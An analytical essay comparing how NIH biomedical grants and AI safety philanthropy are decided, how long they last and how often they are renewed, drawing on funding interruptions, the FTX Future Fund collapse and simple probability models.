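The reply to Lewars is that fortunes from AI companies are already giving researchers more choice, and the figures offer some support for this. In 2025 Longview was the only other funder in the table known to have given more than a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Astralis may join it. Lewars agrees that the new money is a rare opportunity, but he doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. If the new donors mostly give through existing grantmakers, he expects much of the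 money to sit unspent for a long time. Researchers will have more choice only if the new donors pay for staff who can judge grants independently, and experienced grantmakers are scarce.

### What happened when NIH money came late

A list of other funders doesn't show whether researchers manage to get money from them. The best evidence on this from biomedicine comes from Tham and colleagues, who studied R01 grants that the NIH renewed for another multi-year period between 2005 and 2018. In about a fifth of cases, more than 30 days passed between the end of one period and the start of the next, and the median gap among those was 88 days. All the labs eventually got their money, so the results measure only the effect of a delay.

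The economists tracked the people involved by linking the grants to payment records from 33 research universities, and then to tax, earnings and census data. They compared how careers changed in the interrupted labs with how they changed over the same years in labs whose money arrived on time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have followed parallel paths without the interruption.

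The effect of a funding interruption depended heavily on whether the lab had another R01. In labs with only one, an interruption raised people's chance of disappearing from American employment records by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. In labs with several R01s, the effect was almost exactly zero, probably because the lab head could move salaries to another grant for a few months.

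Junior people were affected most. For graduate students and postdocs, the chance of disappearing from the records rose by 6.1 percentage points. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census to estimate that about 70% of the trainees whom an interruption pushed out of American employment had left the country. About 96% of that group published less actively afterwards, so most had not carried on with their research abroad as before. Professors had no measurable loss of employment, and the few who dropped out of the records kept publishing at about the same rate.

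Industry was a poor alternative for people who left after a funding interruption, even though it spends so much on research. Employment outside universities fell after an interruption, when it should have risen if companies had absorbed those people. People who remained employed in the United States earned 20% less than their counterparts in uninterrupted labs, which is hard to reconcile with a move to well-paid company jobs. The earnings result is less certain than the others because it covers only people who had American jobs in every later year, and they may not be typical.

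There is good reason to believe that the delays caused the departures. The interrupted labs weren't obviously weaker, since those with a single R01 had previously published about three more papers a year than the others. The results also held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how many times each lab had resubmitted its application. But the 3-percentage-point effect amounts to only about 25 people, because the sample had about 4,200 people in labs with a single R01 and roughly a fifth of those labs were interrupted. One lab head said that good people "get picked up by other labs," and this must be true of many who left, because most people in interrupted labs stayed employed.

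Outright rejection is probably worse than a delay, but the sample excludes labs that never won their renewal. The effect was no larger for funding gaps of more than 90 days than for shorter ones. Tham and colleagues take this to mean that universities can't bridge even a short gap effectively. Another possibility is that people leave because nobody in the lab knows, when a grant runs out, whether the next one will arrive in a month or never. One technician had already started a new job by the time the lab's money came through.

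The NIH's terminations since 2025 have put more strain on these alternatives. *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026), by Grant Witness, a project that tracks disruption to federal research grants, counts 39 grants that the agency ended in 2025 after their holders had waited a long time for the next year's money. In the years that Tham and colleagues studied, a postdoc from a lab with interrupted funding could look for work in a nearby lab whose grant had arrived on time, but in 2025 that lab might have lost its grant too. Replacing the 1,319 missing R01s at $500,000 each would have cost about $660 million a year, far more than bridge money or disease foundations could have added at short notice. It is too early to know where most of the affected people went, because tax and census records take years to reach researchers.

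### When an alternative funder collapsed

AI safety researchers lost a major alternative funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, which had opened that February and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The fund supported AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. For a few months, researchers in these fields seemed to have a second very large funder, although its open call funded only 69 of more than 1,700 applications.

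The fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and warned grantees that they would probably not receive the money they had been promised. Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge a month earlier, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

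People who had already been paid faced a different problem, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover recent payments. FTX's new managers asked recipients to return their money by the end of February 2023. One American student told Howcroft they were trying to return more than $150,000. A lawyer who had heard from about a dozen worried grantees, with between $100,000 and $2 million each, expected many of them to wait before deciding what to do. Brownell reported on the University of Toronto's plans to repay its grant in *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Western University had earlier said that it was monitoring the situation and had received no claims.

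The research website Our World in Data had avoided the trouble because it had trustees to vet its funding, which few doctoral students have. Its director, Max Roser, told Fortune (2022) that the trustees had rejected a Future Fund offer after checking where the money came from.

The obvious place for many stranded grantees to go was Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from people working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these subjects. It promised to answer urgent requests quickly and to consider the value of continuity. But it expected to reject some applicants, possibly a sizeable fraction, because it was about to raise its standards for grants of this kind.

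*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. Open Philanthropy also paused new funding commitments for work on global catastrophic risks until early 2023. Its staff had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. The Future Fund therefore disappeared when Open Philanthropy had less to spend and was becoming more selective.

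Berger reports that Open Philanthropy helped some of the affected organisations and found strong opportunities through the applications. It also recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to make a career transition. That is less than five times Kettnaker's grant, although it excludes the money that went to organisations.

The collapse of FTX showed that a second funder can make a field look less dependent on its main funder than it is. A researcher who had left a secure job for a grant from FTX's Future Fund would have been better off if the fund had never existed. The collapse also showed how useful the main funder is when another one fails. If Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) failed today, its grantees would have no larger funder to turn to.

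### When Good Ventures withdrew from some areas

The main funder's own withdrawal in 2024 was much milder. Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grants. It kept every program, and the cuts came to less than 10% of any one field's money. The foundation said that working on so many subjects had overstretched its leaders, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision.

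A funder that cuts its overall spending by 5% can still cut all of a specialist's funding. The areas Good Ventures stopped funding included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. It also declined to support research on digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration). Good Ventures still paid for work on chickens, but a scientist who had spent years on shrimp welfare could not quickly switch to it.

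Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals, replaced part of that funding. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but several other projects still lacked secure funding a few months after the announcement. It also raised some money for research on digital minds, but without any long-term commitment.

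Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take up some of the abandoned work and that the affected fields would gain a broader base of funding. Open Philanthropy began looking for such donors sooner than it had planned. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described this period as a major change of direction, as Good Ventures approached its founders' target level of spending.

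Part of the withdrawal was temporary. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding research on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. A researcher with a year of funding from another source could have waited, but one without it would probably have left the field by then.

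## How many people decide independently?

Tens of thousands of people help judge NIH applications each year, while the main AI safety funders have about a hundred staff in total. The gap is much smaller for any one applicant. An NIH application normally goes to one panel and one institute, and since 2025 officials above the institutes have stopped some awards that both had approved. An AI safety researcher can approach several funders at once, but about two-thirds of the funders' staff work at Coefficient Giving.

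### What another decider adds

Suppose that each decider approves a project with probability 0.2. If there is only one, the project has a 20% chance. If there are five and they judge independently, the project fails only when all five refuse it. With n deciders who each approve with probability p, the chance of at least one yes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five people decide independently and each has a 20% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they work from the same strategy or ask the same expert for advice, the chance falls to 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 20%, or 44%. That is about the same chance as two and a half independent deciders would give.

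These figures assume that a project needs only one approval. If an office above the five deciders blocks half of everything they approve, the 67% chance falls to 34%, and no number of deciders below that office can raise it above 50%. Requiring more approvals lowers the chance further. If a project must be approved by all of five offices, and each approves 80% of the projects that reach it, only 33% of projects get through.

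### The NIH's reviewers, panels and institutes

More than 25,000 outside scientists serve on NIH panels each year and deal with nearly 90,000 applications, according to 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a critique by anonymous current and former NIH staff. After the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025, the Center for Scientific Review rescheduled 567 meetings with 18,900 reviewers, or about 33 per meeting (Jacobson, 2026, *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, a presentation by the Center's acting director). Only about three of the 33 reviewers write a critique of any given application.

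The reviewers have also become more varied. Full professors fell from 74% of appointed panel members in 2019 to 46% in 2024, and associate and assistant professors took most of their places. The Center has nearly stopped using the same people repeatedly. A few had sat on 73 or more panels in 12 years.

A panel of 33 is still much closer to one independent decider than to 33, because its members hear the same discussion and the NIH averages their scores into one number. In an experiment with mock NIH panels, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but moved different panels' scores further apart. A scientist who wants a second opinion therefore needs a second panel, but the NIH doesn't let applicants send substantially the same project to two panels at once, so they have to try one after the other.

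The directors of the 24 NIH institutes and centers with research programs can each fund work that another has turned down, but only if it suits their own mission. Someone who studies how diabetes damages the retina could plausibly apply to the eye institute or the diabetes institute, while a hearing loss researcher has one obvious choice. Program officers in each institute also make judgements, but the director makes the final decision.

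### Noise and second chances

Applying again makes sense partly because reviewers disagree so much. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which 43 experienced cancer researchers scored and critiqued 25 real R01 applications under NIH rules. The NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after revision. Scores from two reviewers of the same application were, on average, no closer than scores from two reviewers of different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

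NIH reviewers can separate strong applications from weak ones, but they struggle to rank the strong ones. All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and it's hard to agree on how to rank applications that are nearly equal. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real NIH scores to show that measured agreement often drops to zero among the best applications, even though it was above 0.6 across the full range, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

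The NIH has to choose among strong grant applications. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%. The NIH used to fund nearly every application that scored in roughly the best 9%, but that cutoff fell to the best 4%.

Noise in grant review is bad for science, but it gives rejected work another chance. If a project has a 20% chance with each new panel, it has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. At 13% per attempt, the chance is 34%. Both figures assume the attempts are independent, so they are too low if the applicant improves the proposal and too high if every panel objects to the same thing. Three attempts could also take several years. The calculation applies only because different people may judge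 the project next time. An applicant who goes back to the same program officer at a private foundation can succeed only if the officer has changed their mind.

### From 24 review units to one

Until 2025, first-round review at the NIH was organised by 24 units, the Center for Scientific Review and branches at 23 institutes and centers. All 24 followed the same NIH policies, but their practices varied. The Center handled 77% of applications. In 2024 it reviewed 66,697, while the largest institute branch reviewed 4,373 and several branches reviewed fewer than 300. On 6 March 2025 the NIH announced that it would move all first-round review into the Center, which was managing all of it by 1 June.

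The NIH's main reason for centralising peer review was cost. The institute branches employed about half of the review staff but handled only 23% of applications, so they used roughly three times as many staff per application as the Center. According to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research*, the NIH expected to save more than $65 million a year. Noni Byrnes, who then ran the Center, argued that separating review from funding would reduce bias, since an institute would no longer organise the panels that scored its own applicants. Her successor, Reed, wrote in *One Year Later* that the Center could group applications by their science instead of by the institute that would pay for them, so that similar projects compete with each other.

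Some outsiders liked the idea. Carrie Wolinetz, who advised the NIH director during part of the Biden administration, told Axios that NIH leaders had begun discussing the change before President Trump returned to office. She thought central review could be fairer because standards would vary less between institutes, but she doubted that the NIH could save so much without losing a lot of staff. But the biologist Carl Bergstrom suspected a "power grab" that would help the administration influence individual funding decisions.

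The staff at 27 UNIHTED think the cost comparison was misleading. Institute branches handled applications for large research centers and other complicated projects, which take more work than applications for standard grants. Since the merger, applications that answer the same call for proposals may go to different panels, which makes it harder for program staff to compare them. Many experienced review staff left. Before the merger, changes in review policy went through a committee of review heads from across the NIH and needed the institute directors' approval. The critics write that the Center no longer has to seek anyone's advice or consent. The NIH had also abolished the Center's outside advisory council on 1 April 2025.

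The merger probably changed little for applicants for a standard R01. The Center already reviewed 94% of R01s, and outside scientists still score the applications. The number of panels should grow, because the Center plans to add 52 study sections, mostly by dividing overloaded ones. Applicants for training grants and large research centers lost more, because institute branches used to review most of those applications.

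The clearest loss of independence is in the rules, because a single office now sets review practice for everybody. Reed's *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* explained that, in response to the shutdown, panels would discuss only the best third of applications, and institutes could also consider funding the middle third without discussion. Reed credits the merger with making the fast recovery possible, and the Center did complete a round of review that might otherwise have been cancelled. But NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the emergency rules to the round that ends with the January 2027 councils, because of record application numbers. With 24 separate units, some might have gone back to fuller discussion sooner, and others could have learned from the difference.

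### The end of paylines

At an institute with a payline, the study section came close to making the funding decision, and staff used their discretion mainly near the cut-off. On 21 November 2025 the NIH announced its Unified Funding Strategy, which ended the use of paylines from the January 2026 council round. According to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, institutes must now weigh scientific merit alongside the NIH's mission, the range of topics they support, the distribution of money among places and investigators, and the funds available.

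In principle, the NIH's new funding policy gives more power to its institutes. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Director Shares New Policy to Drive Grant Funding Decisions* (2025) reported that Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said he was "empowering" institute directors to choose a portfolio that meets the needs of science and the public, and denied that the priorities were political. *NIH Announces Unified Funding Strategy to Guide Award Decisions* (2025), from AACOM, an association of osteopathic medical colleges, also notes that institute directors keep their authority over awards. Paylines were also a crude tool, because reviewers are poor at ranking strong applications. If the difference between the 8th and the 12th percentile is mostly noise, relying on a knowledgeable program officer may lead to better choices than relying on the score.

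Whether the directors will use this power independently is less certain. Several signers of a joint statement on the strategy (NIH, 2026) were acting directors, including the head of NIAID. An acting director has less job security than a permanent one and may find it harder to resist pressure from above. The Scientist's opinion article *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) also says the switch caused delays while institutes developed new procedures, but that these delays should be short-lived.

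### Three categories instead of a score

In August 2026 the NIH proposed going further. Panels would still score applications, but nobody outside the review process would see an application's overall score or percentile. The applicant, the program officer, the advisory council and the institute's leaders would see only one of three categories:

- "Most competitive," for the best 25% of scores
- "Competitive," for the next 25%
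- "Not discussed," for the rest

Applicants would still get written critiques, including individual reviewers' ratings on each criterion. In its request for comments, the NIH argued that scores are imprecise estimates and that program officials would use their own expertise more if they couldn't see them. It also said that the National Science Foundation and other large federal funders already work without such scores.

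The categories would be so broad that, at a success rate of about 13%, an institute that funded only applications in the top category would still have to reject roughly half of them, without knowing which ones the panel had liked best. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicts that program officers would build undocumented "shadow rankings" from the written critiques. He also points out that a rejected scientist in the "competitive" category couldn't tell whether the proposal had narrowly missed funding or needed a complete redesign. Universities use the same information to decide who gets bridge money. FASEB asked the NIH to report the categories alongside the scores and to keep a record of review outcomes that others could audit.

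The comment period closed on 13 October 2026, and the NIH promised to publish an analysis of the comments. The NIH had not announced a decision by early November, and DrugMonkey was still describing the change as a proposal on 2 November.

DrugMonkey suspects that institutes already behave as if the proposal were in force. The blogger served on a panel that reviewed applications for funding in fiscal year 2026, and later looked up which ones had won. Few of the highly rated applications seemed to have won, while some with apparently unimpressive scores had. This is weak evidence, because it is one reviewer's recollection of one panel, without access to the final scores. But the blogger reasonably asks what reviewers should write to help the best application win if an institute may fund anything in the top two-thirds.

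The two reforms don't have to reduce the number of independent judgements. If program officers at different institutes have different tastes, giving them more discretion could help unusual projects that panels rank in the middle. If they all have to follow the same priorities from the director's office, the reforms replace hundreds of somewhat independent panels with one shared judgement. In the five-decider example, sharing one judgement lowers a project's chance of getting at least one yes from 67% to 20%.

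### Offices that can only say no

A separate change has added checks above the institutes. Jennifer Troyer, a senior official at the National Human Genome Research Institute until she resigned at the end of 2025, described them in WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). Grants pass through numbered stages before they are awarded, and one of these, "Status 19," used to take a few minutes. Under the new administration, awards she had signed began to get stuck there. Some came back marked as unacceptable by the health department, the White House or its Office of Management and Budget (OMB). About half of the awards going out needed their wording renegotiated.

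The health department's spokeswoman replied that institute directors make the final funding decisions. Troyer's account covers only one institute, but it is first-hand and specific. Both statements can be true, because a director may make the final choice of applications and still be unable to release the money.

The administration has tried to make such checks permanent. A presidential order of August 2025 called for closer oversight of federal grantmaking. In May 2026 OMB proposed rules that would give political appointees final approval of research grants (Vergano 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Under the draft, agency heads would have senior appointees review every discretionary award before it was issued.

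Congress blocked the rule until 11 December through a funding law signed on 2 September. Reports then emerged of a planned presidential order that would let Bhattacharya and OMB's director, Russell Vought, block individual NIH grants. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, objected, and by 23 September the White House was reportedly backing away from the plan, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. On 5 November, Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations had accused other agencies of copying parts of the blocked rule.

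These officials can remove projects from the list but can't fund one that the panels and institutes have rejected, so it would be misleading to count them as extra deciders. The same few offices check every institute's awards, so researchers can't avoid them by applying to a different institute. The NIH still has hundreds of panels, but their number makes little difference to someone who studies a subject that one of these offices dislikes.

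### Who says yes at Coefficient Giving?

At Coefficient Giving, staff recommend grants and Good Ventures or another legal entity awards them. Many of Open Philanthropy's older grant pages name one person as the "grant investigator." The investigator learns about the project, judges its quality and makes the case for it to senior colleagues, work that study sections and program officers share at the NIH. Investigators may consult outside experts, but the experts don't vote.

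Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defended this approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), arguing that a funder hoping for a few very large successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement. One enthusiastic grantmaker can therefore fund an idea that a study section would have given a mediocre average score.

Coefficient Giving has about 70 full-time staff on AI safety, but not all of them are program officers, since an organisation of that size also needs managers, researchers and people to process payments. If half of the 70 evaluated grants, each would have handled six or seven of the 226 grants made in 2025. Even fewer might consider a particular project, because grantmakers specialise. A grantmaker who handles export controls wouldn't evaluate a proposal to study the internal workings of language models. Most applicants probably have one to three potential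 evaluators, about the same as the number of NIH reviewers who write a critique.

An applicant to Coefficient Giving can't try another panel next year. Colleagues there share a strategy, a budget and a chain of command, and they can easily find out why one of them turned a project down. A separate AI governance team gives a second chance to some projects that fall between policy and technical research. Still, colleagues may share one judgement more often than the assumed half of the time.

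The donors can also overrule all the program officers at once. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including shrimp welfare, and program officers who favored grants in those areas could no longer make them with its money. The offices above the NIH institutes have similar power, though Good Ventures is spending its founders' own money.

Some projects are never considered. Coefficient Giving accepts applications but finds most of its grants through its own research, so a newcomer without contacts may go unnoticed. An NIH applicant whose paperwork is in order can at least expect three scientists to read the proposal.

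### Recommenders and regrantors

Other AI safety funders have much smaller staffs. Longview has about 13 people working on AI safety, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about eight each, and most of the rest one or two. The OpenAI Foundation had only two in the summer of 2026, despite its large budget. But some funders let outsiders make the decisions, so a small staff doesn't always mean that few people decide.

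The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, in which several recommenders read the applications and each states how valuable it would be to give an organisation its first dollars, then its next ones. A computer program then simulates each recommender spending a share of the budget, with each additional dollar going where that person values it most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers. The donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, decides how much weight each recommender gets and has the final say.

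The fund designed the process to favour a project that one recommender loves over one that everybody mildly likes. Suppose six recommenders have equal shares of a $12 million budget. If five of them see no value in a project and the sixth thinks it is the best in the round, it can still get up to $2 million. On an NIH panel, the five low scores would pull down the average, and the project would probably not be funded. Discussion and the donor's choice of whom to invite make the recommenders less independent, but a project still needs only one strong supporter. Lightcone Commons uses the same process.

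Manifund goes further by giving people called regrantors budgets to spend on their own judgement. A regrantor doesn't have to persuade a committee, though Manifund checks that each grant is legal and unlikely to do serious harm. If one regrantor turns a researcher down, the researcher can ask another right away. But Manifund's grants are so small that even several together would not pay for a research group.

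These arrangements also separate who provides the money from who decides how to spend it. Moskovitz's contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from the same fortune as Coefficient Giving's grants, but different people allocate it. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down is therefore helped more by $1 million of Moskovitz's money that other people allocate than by $1 million from another donor who asks Coefficient Giving what to fund.

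### When one yes is too many

When more people decide independently, it is also more likely that one of them will fund a harmful project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish. If each can publish alone, whoever is most optimistic about the consequences decides for the group, even if everyone means well and most would not publish. In AI safety, the equivalent might be a grant for research that also makes dangerous systems easier to build.

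The effect can be large. Suppose funders estimate the value of a harmful project with random errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those errors equals the size of the harm, each funder mistakes the project for a good one 16% of the time. The table compares this project with an unusual but valuable one that each funder approves 20% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the unusual good project gets money |
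|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 20% |
| Five independent funders, one yes needed | 58% | 67% |
| Five independent funders, two yeses needed | 18% | 26% |

The table suggests that the curse is serious even with a handful of funders, though defenders of diverse funding sometimes argue that it is serious with hundreds but mild with so few. Five funders are enough to raise the risk from 16% to 58%, and 15 would raise it to 93%.

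A better reply is that funders can talk to each other. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information and reasoning before anyone acts, and propose a "principle of conformity" in which each person gives weight to what the others would do. Requiring two funders to agree is a crude version of this, and it reduces the risk from the harmful project almost to the level of a single funder. But it also removes most of the benefit for the unusual good project, because the two projects look alike from the outside, in that most funders dislike both. The more funders defer to each other, the more they act like a single funder.

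The value of a single funder's veto depends on how many AI safety projects could do serious harm. Most failed grants only waste money, for example on a course that trains nobody or a paper that nobody reads, and preventing that waste does not justify giving one organisation a veto over the field. A philanthropic veto would probably not stop a dangerous project with commercial value, because the project could find investors instead. A single funder can also make mistakes. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, which some people worried about AI now think did harm by helping to speed up the AI race. More funders would not have prevented that grant, although a rule requiring a second funder to agree might have.

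Biomedicine has tried a compromise that fits this problem better than either extreme. In 2017 the health department set up a special review that proposals had to pass before the NIH could fund research that might make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. Other proposals went through the usual panels and institutes. AI safety funders could likewise agree to consult each other about the few projects that might do great harm and decide separately about the rest.

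## How long do grants last, and how often must they be renewed?

An NIH research grant usually lasts four or five years. Large AI safety grants more often last two or three, and a grant to an individual can be as short as a few months, so most AI safety researchers have to reapply for funding more often. But competition is very hard for a biomedical scientist whose grant ends. The NIH funded only 13% of the research project grant applications it reviewed in fiscal year 2025. AI safety funders don't seem to publish a comparable figure.

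### Two kinds of renewal at the NIH

The NIH has dozens of types of grant, but a few account for most of what an individual scientist is likely to hold.

| Award | Usual length | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| R01 | 4 or 5 years | One research project |
| R21 | 2 years | Exploratory work, up to $275,000 in total before overhead |
| R03 | 2 years | A small project |
| R15 | 3 years | Research at institutions that do relatively little of it |
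| R35 | 5 years or more | One investigator's whole research program |

The lengths of the three smaller grants come from *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026). Jeremy Berg ran the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, one of the larger NIH institutes, from 2003 to 2011. That institute normally awards R35s for five years, while the National Cancer Institute's version can run for seven, as long as a Howard Hughes appointment. An R35 holder can also change research direction without a new application. NIH (2026) announced in October that it would use R35s more widely.

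R01s and similar awards usually last four or five years. They averaged $606,438 a year in fiscal 2024, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The agency spent $20.0 billion on them, enough for about 33,000 awards of that size, of which 7,000 were newly won. If 7,000 began every year, each would have to last about 4.7 years to keep 33,000 running, which is consistent with that range.

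The NIH normally releases an R01 grant's money one year at a time, and it calls each release after the first a "non-competitive renewal." Grant Witness' *NIH Funding Curves* (2026) explains that these generally need no full peer review if the work is progressing and the paperwork is in order. A competitive renewal is a request for another multi-year period after the first one ends. It goes through full peer review and can be rejected.

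Berg reports that the NIH has historically granted 98% to 99% of yearly renewals. A five-year grant must be renewed four times, so at those rates its holder has a 92% to 96% chance of receiving all five years of funding.

### Grant lengths in AI safety

Nobody can compute a reliable median for AI safety from Coefficient Giving's public grants database, because many entries give an amount and a date but no length. Announcements and older grant pages do give the length of some large grants, including these:

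| Recipient | Year | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million | 5 years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2021 | $11.4 million | 5 years |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 3 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years |
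| Redwood Research | 2022 | $10.7 million | 18 months |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | $25.6 million | 3 years |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70 million | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years |

All three university grants lasted five years, as long as the longer R01s. The six grants to organisations outside universities had a median length of two and a half years. These are some of the largest and best-documented grants in the field, so the medians are a poor guide to the length of a typical grant. University groups may get longer grants partly because a doctorate takes about five years, and a professor who admits a student without knowing how to pay for the last three puts that student's career at risk.

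Individuals get the shortest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's published lists include many stipends for three, four, six or twelve months, often to let someone try research or finish one project. Doctoral students are the main exception, and those with long fellowships have more secure funding than the directors of many AI safety nonprofits. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship offered up to five years of support, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has run a similar program.

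The Survival and Flourishing Fund works on a yearly cycle. A nonprofit that relies on it can save some of one year's grant for the next, but it can't count on the next year's recommenders liking its work as much.

It is even harder to find out how often funders renew grants. Some grantees have secured funding for many years. The Berkeley center secured ten years of funding with only one renewal, and its second grant was twice the size of the first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received four general support grants from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, for one, three, two and two years. Some of these overlapped, so Open Philanthropy was adding to the institute's budget before earlier grants ran out.

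But a list of grants leaves out refusals. If an organisation appears in 2023 and never again, it may have closed, found another donor or never asked for more, or Coefficient Giving may have turned it down. Some funders soften a refusal with an exit grant, a final payment that gives the recipient time to find other money. When Open Philanthropy stopped running its criminal justice program in 2021, it gave the program's staff $50 million over three and a half years to start an independent organisation. It is unknown how many AI safety grantees get anything similar. This matters a lot to them, because a two-year grant with a dependable year of exit funding gives nearly as much warning as a three-year grant.

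### The odds of ten years' funding

Suppose that a scientist has a five-year grant and a 46% chance of renewing it for another five. The 46% is illustrative, not a measured NIH renewal rate. The scientist's chance of ten years' funding is then 46%. Someone on two-year grants needs four successive renewals to reach ten years. If each succeeds with probability r, the chance of winning all four is r⁴, so matching the scientist's odds requires

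r = 0.46^(1/4) ≈ 0.82

A researcher on one-year grants must win nine renewals to stay funded for ten years, and needs a 92% chance of winning each one to have a 46% chance of winning them all. With k renewals, the required chance for each is 0.46^(1/k).

| Grant length | Renewals needed | Success rate needed each time for 46% odds of ten years | Odds of ten years if each renewal succeeds 80% of the time |
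|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 46% | 80% |
| 3 years | 3 | 77% | 51% |
| 2 years | 4 | 82% | 41% |
| 1 year | 9 | 92% | 13% |
| 6 months | 19 | 96% | 1% |

An 80% renewal rate would be generous for five-year grants, but with one-year grants, about seven in eight researchers would lose their funding within ten years. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 46% as the renewal rate for five-year grants. If that rate were only 25%, two-year grants would still need to be renewed 71% of the time and one-year grants 86%.

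Even when the ten-year odds are equal, a five-year grant offers more security than a series of one-year grants. A scientist with a five-year grant is sure of funding through year five, provided the yearly instalments arrive. A researcher on one-year grants with a 92% renewal rate has a 29% chance of losing funding before then. That makes it risky to start a project that will produce no results for three years, even if the funder would have been willing to wait.

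The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every grantee has the same chance at each renewal. Suppose instead that half of all grantees are certain of renewal every time and the other half have a 64% chance. The average chance is 82%, but a randomly chosen grantee has a 58% chance of getting through four renewals, not 45%, because the weaker grantees drop out early and those who remain are mostly safe. This probably describes a private funder fairly well, since the same staff judge a grantee each time and have usually made up their minds after the second grant. The higher figure is less reassuring for grantees who need the same program officer to stay in the job, or the donors to stay interested in the subject.

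### How often NIH applicants succeed

The NIH's success rate is the number of applications it funds in a year divided by the number it reviews that year. The official figures for research project grants, which include R01s, are as follows.

| Fiscal year | Applications | New and renewed awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
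| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

The rates for R01s and similar grants were almost the same, at 21.6%, 18.7% and 13.0%. The drop in awards lowered the 2025 rate more than the rise in applications did. The 2025 rate would have been 14.7% if the number of applications had stayed at its 2024 level, and 16.4% if the number of awards had.

In 2025, 35,214 investigators applied for a new R01-equivalent grant, many of them more than once, and 5,885 (17%) received at least one (NIH, 2026). This is higher than the 13% success rate because that rate counts each application separately. Some accounts give the success rate as 17%, including an opinion article in The Scientist that also reports 5,885 R01-equivalent awards, but these figures match the NIH's count of people rather than awards.

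NIH calls investigators "at-risk" if they have held a substantial NIH grant before and will have no NIH funding the following year unless they win an award now. In 2023, 27.0% of at-risk investigators who applied for a new R01-equivalent grant got one, compared with 16.9% in 2025. They made up 41% of the previous grantees who applied in 2025. These figures leave out competitive renewals, which have usually had better odds than new applications, so the at-risk group's overall chances were somewhat better.

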